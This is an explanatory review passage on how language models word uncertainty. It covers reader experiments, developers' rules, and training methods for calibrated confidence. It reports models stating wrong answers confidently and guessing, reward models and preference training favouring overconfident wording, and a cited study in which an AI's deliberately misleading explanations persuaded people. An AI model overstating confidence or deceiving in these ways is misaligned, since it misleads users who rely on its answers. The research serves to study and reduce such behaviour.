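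The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of hedges alone, because the researchers asked the models to explain why they were unsure, so the answers also contained reasons for doubt. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity, but its long hedged explanation included the objection that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, and its short one ended by naming a different option as correct. A reader who gave these answers a low rating may have been responding to the argument as much as to the words "I am not sure".

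### Wording that matches model confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked how readers would have done if the wording had always matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, their rule used the "not sure" version when model confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" from there up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. They applied the rule to ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the participant had happened to see the version the rule would have chosen.

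| Model | ECE of user confidence under the rule | AUROC of user confidence under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Compared with the default explanations, the rule reduced the calibration gap by about 70% for GPT-3.5 and by about half for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, readers became better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which was possible because the model was underconfident. The discrimination gap shrank by one to two thirds. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

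These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the two thresholds for each model to give the best scores on the same ratings that they then reported. When they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, so a little over half of each improvement remained. That average includes some thresholds that no developer would choose, so a sensible rule chosen in advance would probably score between the two sets of figures.

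The simulation could also underestimate the benefit. Its participants had seen "I am sure" attached to answers regardless of the model's confidence, so they had no reason to treat the phrase as informative. People who every day used an assistant that followed the rule might learn that its hedges reflected the model's confidence.

Participants judged the answers better but didn't make better decisions. On the exam questions, they also gave their own answer after reading the model's, as a measure of reliance. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Applying the rule didn't change their accuracy. Participants who knew an answer was doubtful didn't necessarily know the right one, and the experiment gave them no way to look it up.

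### Using an answer or looking it up

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants played a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Marvin helped them with the capitals of countries such as Palau, and the researchers chose capitals that few people know. For each question, participants said whether they would rely on Marvin's answer or look up the capital later.

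In the first setting, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…". They relied on Marvin 86% of the time after a plain opening and 89% after one that stressed certainty, such as "I'm certain it's". After a hedge, the figure was about 10%. Some of the individual phrases were in between:

| Opening words | Share who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 100% |
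| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

With 25 people, each person accounts for four percentage points. Versions of "I'm not confident, maybe it's" that were identical or differed only in the contraction ranged from 0% to 20%, so a small difference between two phrases means little. The gap between "likely" and "probable" is harder to attribute to chance, although the words are near synonyms. Most of the hedges included in the 10% figure were emphatic, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and an assistant that writes "I think" would cause much less doubt.

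Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take the absence of any marker as a sign that the model is certain. The decisions are consistent with this, but nobody asked the participants how sure they thought Marvin was. They may simply have expected an AI assistant to get capitals right, and had no reason to doubt it until it hedged. Either explanation would account for their reliance on plain statements. An experiment could distinguish the two by first showing participants that Marvin was often wrong, because people who rely on its record should then stop relying on its plain statements.

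The percentages also don't show how strongly people believed the answers. A person's choice to rely on an answer or look it up shows only whether their confidence is above some threshold. If everyone thought a plain answer was 70% likely to be right and considered that good enough, reliance would be 100%. Participants in the first setting also never saw which city Marvin would name, so they had none of the other information readers normally use to judge an answer.

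### Lasting effects of confident mistakes

The later settings showed full answers, and participants found out after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. For someone who thinks an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected gain from relying on it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

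so it pays to rely on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. The points didn't affect what the participants were paid.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 new people for each of three versions. In the calibrated version, Marvin always sounded certain when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. Participants made the right decision in 97% of rounds, and after 20 rounds they followed the wording almost perfectly. In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded certain, while in the underconfident version, five were right but hedged. In both, the wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds.

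| Version | Good decisions in the unreliable rounds | Good decisions in the later, reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Someone who always followed Marvin's wording would have scored 75% in the first 20 rounds of either version and 100% after that. Participants who had seen the confident mistakes were still well below 100% at the end. Over 30 rounds, the difference between 86% and 98% is about four decisions. These participants also relied on 9% of the hedged answers, although every hedged answer in their version was wrong. In the calibrated version, participants relied on 7% of the hedged answers in the early rounds and about 1% after 20 rounds. Seeing the confident mistakes seems to have made all of Marvin's wording less useful to participants, including the hedges, which had been accurate throughout.

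Their caution was understandable, because nobody had told them that Marvin had improved, but it lost them points under the scoring rule. Even in the unreliable rounds, about two thirds of the answers that sounded certain were right, so relying on all of them would have gained about a third of a point per answer on average. The underconfident version misled people just as often, but they recovered, possibly because a confident mistake took a point away, while an unnecessary hedge only made them miss a chance to gain one.

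This difference between the versions is uncertain because the groups were small. The researchers also dropped the 20% of participants with the lowest scores to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those people may just have been slow to learn how Marvin used words, in which case the results overstate how adaptable readers are.

### Plain statements and emphatic ones

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied both the tone and the detail of answers, and found that detailed answers with "medium confidence" changed people's beliefs most. Medium confidence meant plain statements, with neither hedges nor expressions such as "undoubtedly", which the researchers had found to be the model's default style. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that readers reward an assistant for sounding balanced.

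The 304 participants saw factual claims and opinions. They placed each on a scale from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI response, and then placed it again. This measures how far an answer moves a belief, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured where the belief ended up. Wu and colleagues define

belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

where a is 1 if the response supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A reader who goes from 30 to 45 after a supporting response has a belief shift of 15. Since 45 is still below the midpoint, this reader hasn't switched sides, and a study that recorded only true-or-false decisions would have found no effect.

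| Tone of the response | Average belief shift |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Plain | 15.6 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 |

Plain statements also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did. The researchers found no such effect for emphatic statements. Their analysis compares both tones with hedging but not with each other, so the evidence that plain statements were more effective than emphatic ones is weaker than the evidence that both were more effective than hedged ones. Detailed responses, which contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, were also more effective than those with one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The effects of detail and tone were roughly independent.

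Like the Marvin experiment, this study found that readers give a plain statement at least as much weight as one that insists on its certainty. Hedging had less effect here, reducing the average shift by a third, whereas in the Marvin experiment it cut reliance from 86% to about 10%. One possible reason is that a modest change in belief can change many yes-or-no decisions if people are close to their threshold. Participants in the later study also saw an answer with a source attached, and could have some idea of their own beforehand. Tone mattered more when their initial belief was weak, as it is for most people on questions such as the capital of Palau.

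The AI was always right about the factual claims, although the participants didn't know this. The experiment can therefore show what makes answers persuasive, but not whether readers believe wrong answers too easily. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% before they read the AI's responses to 80% afterwards. They misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of all trials, which suggests that some read quickly. The sample was also unusual, as 85% had a university degree and 94% had at least moderate trust in AI.

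### The cost of a hedge

Hedges sometimes pushed readers away from the AI's position. Wu and colleagues counted 553 such trials after hedged responses, 429 after plain ones and 425 after emphatic ones. On the factual claims, these shifts took readers further from the truth.

So experiments on hedging need to measure how often people rely on right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and readers accept 90% of them regardless of whether they are right. They accept 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. If the assistant now hedges every answer and readers accept only 60%, they accept 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. That is nine fewer wrong answers but also 21 fewer right ones, and still only 70% of the answers they accept are right. A hedge improves readers' judgement only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

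Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested first-person hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). According to Wu and colleagues, the hedges in that experiment reduced people's overreliance on incorrect answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues report in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) that participants' reactions were also highly sensitive to how the model phrased its uncertainty.

Grammatical person might matter because "I'm not sure when the library opened" reports low model confidence and suggests that someone else may know, whereas "It isn't clear when the library opened" reports weak evidence and suggests that looking it up may not help. The Marvin experiment found no visible difference between the two kinds of phrase. Reliance was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 8% for "It is not clear, maybe it's", a difference of one person. But both phrases also contained "maybe", and reliance was already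 so low that any difference would have been hard to see.

### Labels and percentages

A developer could leave the answer's wording unchanged and show model confidence separately, such as in a label or percentage under the answer. A percentage avoids the vagueness of "probably" only if readers know what it refers to.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, aged 16 to 29, and found that they understood "confidence" in several ways. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the response was right. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't have to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

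These readings lead to different expectations about an answer with ten claims and a label of 85%. If the label is the probability that the whole answer is right, the reader should expect no mistakes in most such answers, but if it is the share of accurate claims, they should expect one or two mistakes in every answer. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but their readings show that a well-calibrated number can mislead someone who takes it to measure something else.

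The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Some answers came with a label of high or low confidence, or with a figure of 85% or 30%. Others came with source icons, sometimes with an added sentence, such as a warning that few sources agreed. A control group saw the answer alone. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed, how much they would trust the chatbot and what they thought of it overall. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked again about trust and overall impression.

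The confidence and source displays had small effects on these ratings at first, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the display. This experiment is far larger than the others, but each person judged only one exchange, and the researchers wrote the examples and set the confidence levels themselves. It can therefore show whether people react to a display, but not whether a real model's confidence estimates would help them find its mistakes over time. Several members of the team worked at Meta, which offers its own chatbot.

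In the interviews, people expected to react strongly to a wrong answer labelled as high confidence, and one said he would probably stop using AI. They thought they would be more forgiving if the label had warned them. The experiment showed little sign of either reaction, since the displays no longer affected trust after the reveal. Such reactions may require repeated mistakes, as in the 50 rounds with Marvin, or a more serious question than a stranger's question about gardening.

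A survey of 1,000 regular users by the same team suggests that few people look for a confidence figure on their own. Nearly 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, usually by searching online or looking at the sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common methods. People may overstate how often they check answers, but they have no obvious reason to understate their use of this one method. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, so they may want the information without thinking to ask for it.

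A display can also apply to parts of an answer. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct responses, the same trade-off that hedges involve. They also cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which highlighting parts of an answer according to their factuality made the answer easier to check and increased people's trust, which is an improvement only if the answers are reliable.

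### Citations and explanations

Citations seem to make readers more confident, even if they don't open the links. One of the interviewees took a link as a sign that the system had done research. Warren and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues in which people looked for information with an AI's help. Those who received sources with its responses were more confident in their own final answers, and the sources appeared to make the responses more credible. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained.

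The benefit thus came from checking, but many participants in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment didn't open the links. The *DeepTRACE* audit found many citations that didn't support their claims, so readers who are reassured by a link without opening it will often be misled about the evidence. The interviewees preferred designs that showed the relevant passage next to the answer, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people engage more with sources when a drop-down button shows the text.

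Wu and colleagues can't say how much of the effect of detail came from the citations, because their detailed responses also had more facts and statistics. This matters because an extra independent source is usually better support for a claim than an extra detail.

Explanations create a similar problem, since a model can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which an AI gave misleading explanations that called false claims true or true claims false. People found these more persuasive than accurate explanations, and came to believe more misinformation and less accurate information. The result may not apply to an assistant explaining an unintentional error, because a deceptive system can choose whatever argument works best.

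Other experiments have found that explanations help. In a 2024 study by Vera Schmitt and colleagues, also summarised by Wu and colleagues, crowdworkers checked facts much more accurately with AI support, especially when the AI explained its verdict in ordinary text. They performed nearly as well as journalists. Both results make sense if explanations draw readers towards whatever answer they support, which helps when the AI is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. Explanations would protect readers from the AI's occasional mistakes only if those for wrong answers looked weaker than those for right ones, but in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers could barely tell the two apart.

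## How deployed assistants word their answers, and how training shapes the wording

How developers train an assistant affects whether its right and wrong answers sound different. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules saying that their models should express uncertainty. In 2023, assistants rarely did so unless prompted to.

### Markers of certainty and doubt in 2023

Zhou and colleagues gave each of nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice exam questions with 49 different prompts. About 5% of answers included any marker of certainty or doubt when the prompt contained only the question, compared with 16% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning and 65% when it asked the model to express its certainty.

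Across the prompts that asked for more than just an answer, 20% of replies stressed certainty and 14% hedged. Of the replies that stressed certainty, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged ones. The wording carried some information about accuracy, but a reader who took "I'm certain" literally would have been misled almost half the time.

The 5% and the 47% come from different situations. Almost all the emphatic answers came from prompts that asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, so 47% isn't the error rate of emphatic answers in ordinary chats. The 5% may be too low for ordinary chats, because a question that ends with four lettered options encourages the model to reply with just a letter. But Yona, Aharoni and Geva found no hedges in answers from the Gemini and GPT models of the time even when the questions had no options.

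### Guessing and declining since 2025

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. These are a few examples the researchers picked, so they can't show how common such answers are.

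OpenAI, where three of the four researchers work, announced the paper in a post that gave rates for two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. Yet when it answered, it was still wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The test's questions were chosen because models found them hard, so mistakes should be rarer in everyday use.

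Declining to answer is also different from hedging, and Liu and Cohan tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only on hedging when asked to.

### Developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, ranks the possible responses to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have.

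OpenAI's ranking depends on whether the answer is right, while Anthropic's rule depends on whether the wording matches the model's own confidence. Suppose an assistant always answers 1911 when asked when the library opened, states 99% confidence, and is wrong. Stating 1911 plainly is the worst outcome on OpenAI's list but doesn't break Anthropic's rule. Following either rule well requires telling doubtful answers from reliable ones, since hedging every answer would turn the assistant's best outcomes into second-best ones. The documents are evidence of what the companies want, but measuring how their models behave requires tests.

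### How a calibrated model can make things up

Some wrong answers originate in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make false statements of certain kinds even if its training text contains no errors.

Suppose someone's birthday doesn't appear in the training text. If the model has to name a date, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. The software then picks one date, and the model outputs a plain statement such as "03-07", which is wrong 364 times out of 365. A reader who sees only that date can't tell that the model gave every other date about the same probability. The model could write "I don't know" instead, but a base model learns to do that only about as often as people did in similar texts.

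To estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, the researchers use an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. If many facts appear exactly once in a sample, there are probably many others that the sample missed altogether. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of the model's miscalibration. Suppose there are 100 million examples about birthdays and 20% of them contain a fact that appears only once. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound is

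0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

So if the model is calibrated in this sense, at least 18% of its replies about birthdays will be wrong.

An assistant could still avoid such errors despite the proof. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no mistakes of this kind. It would no longer be calibrated as a predictor of its training text, but users don't need it to be. Post-training could move a model in this direction if developers reward it for admitting ignorance instead of guessing.

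### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never scores lower. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but under its grading instructions such a reply may still score lower than an otherwise fair answer that contains invented facts.

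They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The formula gives a penalty of 9 for a threshold of 90% and 3 for a threshold of 75% (the paper's text gives 2 for 75%, which appears to be a slip). At the 75% threshold, an answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. A model should therefore decline to give the first answer and give the second.

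Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22 if only right answers count. If each wrong answer also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so both would have done better by declining every question. Neither model had been told about a penalty, so this isn't a fair test of how they would respond to one.

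The question should state the threshold because different uses call for different levels of caution. Someone looking for ideas may want a guess that is 30% likely to be right, while a pharmacist wouldn't. If the threshold is stated, one model can in principle do well at every threshold. The researchers call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without having to ask the model for a probability.

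The mathematics shows which strategy earns the most points, but the paper doesn't report an experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less. How much the scoring affects real assistants depends on how closely developers train for these tests. GPT-5-thinking-mini is some evidence that developers don't have to train closely for them, since OpenAI released it even though it declined half the questions on a test where declining lowers the score.

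The argument also explains guessing better than it explains the lack of hedges. On a multiple-choice test, a program that reads only the chosen letter will give "I think it's B" the same mark as "B". Training on such a test would teach a model to give an answer, but not to stop saying "I think".

### Raters' preferences

Human feedback is a more likely reason for the missing hedges. In a common form of post-training, raters choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

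Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the version fine-tuned on instructions both hedged more often than they stressed certainty, while the version trained with human feedback did the reverse. LLaMA-2 chat models also stressed certainty more than their base models did. These comparisons suggest that human feedback contributed to the difference, but they can't isolate its effect. The LLaMA-2 chat models had also been instruction-tuned, and the GPT-3 versions may differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

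The researchers then looked for hedges and expressions of certainty in four public datasets of preferences.

| Kind of wording | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Stressing certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text more often than text with either kind of marker, including the emphatic kind. Both kinds were also slightly more common in rejected texts. This matches the experiments on readers, in which plain statements were at least as persuasive as emphatic ones.

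Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters prefer the plain version of an answer to the hedged version 55% of the time. Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer, which here is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. In theory, the assistant that best balances reward against staying close to its starting point has

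new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its old behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one increase by a factor of e^2.0, or about 7.4. An assistant that used to hedge half of its answers would then hedge only about 12% of them. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, but the example shows why a slight bias in the data may matter.

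It is less clear whether raters dislike the hedges themselves. In the survey of nine models, hedged answers were wrong more often than emphatic ones, so raters who could recognise some of the mistakes would reject more hedged texts even if they ignored the hedges. Hedged texts might also be longer or vaguer. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its preferences may not come from people. To test whether the hedge itself matters, researchers have to change how confidently an answer is worded and keep its content the same.

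### Reward models that favour confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' preferences. They made two copies of each answer, adding a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. A system prompt explained the scale. Although the copies differed only in the score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, both for answers that the original dataset marked as better and for those it marked as worse.

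The experiment used numbers to express confidence, which few assistants do unprompted. Zhou and colleagues tested wording instead. They gave an open reward model the question "What is the capital of X?" for various countries, followed by a phrase such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86. But these replies contained only the opening words, and a reward model trained on complete answers may treat such fragments differently from full replies.

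Leng and colleagues also measured the effect of training an assistant with such a reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Models trained with PPO or a related method mostly stated confidence levels at the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale.

The paper reports that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but its results are mixed. When Llama3-8B answered without first reasoning in writing, PPO lowered its ECE on four of the six datasets, probably because accuracy rose on the same four. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 72% to 76% and ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equaled its accuracy plus its ECE, so confidence rose slightly, from 0.926 to 0.937, and calibration improved because accuracy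 rose more.

A variant of the experiment provides better evidence that the reward model was responsible. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts hadn't asked for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to reward. When the researchers added that request to some of the prompts and kept the same reward model, ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO on five of the six datasets. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 on all six, as one would expect if nearly every answer received the same confidence score.

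The researchers tried two remedies. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other removes the confidence score c, a number from 0 to 1, before the reward model scores the answer, and then adjusts the reward r by

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (c − 0.5)

Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points to an answer whose reward is 1 above average and subtracts 0.8 from one whose reward is 1 below. Neither remedy needs an answer key, but both use the reward model's scores or the raters' preferences in place of correctness. If the reward model scores a wrong answer highly, the assistant still gets a higher reward for sounding sure of it.

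Both remedies lowered ECE on most tests but often barely improved discrimination. On CommonsenseQA, the second remedy reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, while its AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.584. On the science test SciQ, the first remedy gave Mistral-7B an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes despite being almost perfectly calibrated. Scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. The researchers didn't measure whether the assistants' ordinary wording became more or less assertive.

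### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration concerns token probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's probabilities for the answers A to D on exam questions before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the two charts, explain why the first figure is so low. Pre-training penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If its high probabilities were systematically too high or too low, a simple rescaling would reduce the penalty, and training can usually find such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning has a different target, so it has no comparable mechanism for preserving this calibration.

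An ECE of 0.074 is still low compared with many figures for stated confidence, and a temperature adjustment might reduce it, as it did for the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues also found worse calibration after instruction tuning, but they measured stated confidence. The GPT-4 result doesn't show how the model worded its answers, because a model can assign a probability of 0.6 to an option and still state it without hedging.

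### Rewarding an honest probability

Training can also target stated confidence directly. A developer needs a score that a model can't improve by exaggerating, and the Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of r. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and the first is smallest, at zero, when r equals p. If p is 0.6, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, reporting 90% gives 0.33, and reporting 100% gives 0.40. A score can look sensible and still reward overconfidence. If the score used the distance between confidence and outcome instead of its square, reporting 60% would give an expected score of 0.48 and reporting 100% would give 0.40, so the model would do best by reporting 100%.

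A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and rating them at 0%, because the term p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 as well as when p is 1. A developer who uses the score therefore also has to make sure the answers stay accurate.

*ConfTuner* applies the Brier score to the tokens in which a model reports its confidence. After the model has answered a question and written "Confidence:", the method reads the probability qᵢ of each possible figure from 0% to 100% and computes

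loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each figure is penalised according to how far it is from the outcome and how likely the model was to report it. The researchers prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only one answer to each question and a record of whether it was right, so nobody has to decide in advance what confidence the model ought to have.

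They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives averages over all five datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
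| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Unlike the adjusted reward models, *ConfTuner* clearly improved both calibration and discrimination. But its AUROC was still below 0.7, which means many wrong answers had higher confidence than right ones. Llama's accuracy also fell on all five datasets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points.

Calibration depended on the training questions. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.041 when the researchers trained it on HotpotQA, but 0.231 when they trained it on school mathematics. A developer who calibrates a model on one kind of question can't assume that its confidence figures will be well calibrated on another.

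Two further results cast doubt on whether the trained model uses special access to its own knowledge. First, the trained Llama was better than GPT-4o at judging GPT-4o's answers, with an average ECE of 0.097 compared with 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.595. Second, when Llama had to state its confidence before answering, its AUROC was still 0.643, compared with 0.674 when it answered first. Much of what it learned may therefore be how to recognize hard questions. This ability is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but calling it introspection would be misleading.

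The researchers also asked the trained Llama to express doubt in words and used GPT-4o to convert the wording into percentages. Average ECE fell from 0.191 in the original model to 0.148, and AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.682. Judging by GPT-4o's percentages, training on numbers had improved the wording too. No people read the answers, so the experiment didn't measure user confidence. The prompt also asked for uncertainty, so the results don't show whether the model would hedge on its own.

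### A negative result with Gemma 3

Training a model to state its confidence can also make things worse. For *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) published a plan before running the experiment, which makes it harder to report only the attempts that work. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that stated near-maximum confidence for almost 98% of its answers to trivia questions.

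For each of 2,000 training questions, the model gave ten answers, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on mistakes. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The target for the remaining questions was almost always 95%, so the model learned to write a high figure whatever the question.

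Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control experiment that assigned the same targets to questions at random, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement required targets that matched the questions. This second attempt wasn't part of the published plan and involved only one model and one training run, so it needs replication.

The retrained model used only two figures for almost all its answers.

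| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The paper doesn't report expected calibration error (ECE), but these numbers imply a value of about 0.18. The model was overconfident when it expressed high confidence and underconfident when it expressed low confidence, although a reader who knew the table could treat 95% as 77% and 5% as 22%. This coarse result probably reflects the training data, in which the model had answered about 85% of questions either correctly all ten times or incorrectly all ten times.

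Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same as in the filtered version. Training on wrong answers can't fully explain the drop, because the filtered version used only right ones. On the exam collection MMLU, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the answer format also changed, and the study's results don't show how much that contributed.

Cacioli describes the method as compressing the agreement among ten samples, which has an AUROC of 0.999, into a single stated figure. The 0.999 is a misleading benchmark because it comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, which requires an answer key. Without one, a developer could only count how many answers agreed, and would get a less accurate signal.

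### Training for the reader's calibration

These methods judge a model by what it states. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Suppose an assistant writes a paragraph about the library, and a reader then estimates the probabilities of several opening years. If the assistant writes "I estimate a 70% chance that it opened in 1911", the reader can give that year about 70%. If it writes "The library opened in 1911", the reader may give that year 95%. The training rewards the assistant for how good the reader's forecasts are, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward even if nobody asks for a number.

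Band and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B on examples of long answers that contained such statements of confidence, then used reinforcement learning with this reward. Language models acted as the readers during training because it would be impractical to have people read every answer. In tests with both automated and human readers, the readers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated than when they read answers from models trained mainly to be factual, and accuracy was similar. The improvement in calibration extended to scientific and biomedical questions that differed from the training material.

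Steyvers and colleagues had a similar aim, but they only used their wording rule to choose among versions of an answer that a model had already written. Band and colleagues changed the model itself. They also improved user confidence in whole paragraphs, where a reader may have to judge many claims at once.

The reward depends only on the reader's forecast and the correct answer. The stated 70% doesn't have to match the share of repeated answers that give 1911, or any state inside the network, and the claim doesn't need a source. If the only evidence for 1911 is an undated web page, the assistant can earn full reward without mentioning it, provided that answers of that kind are correct 70% of the time on average.
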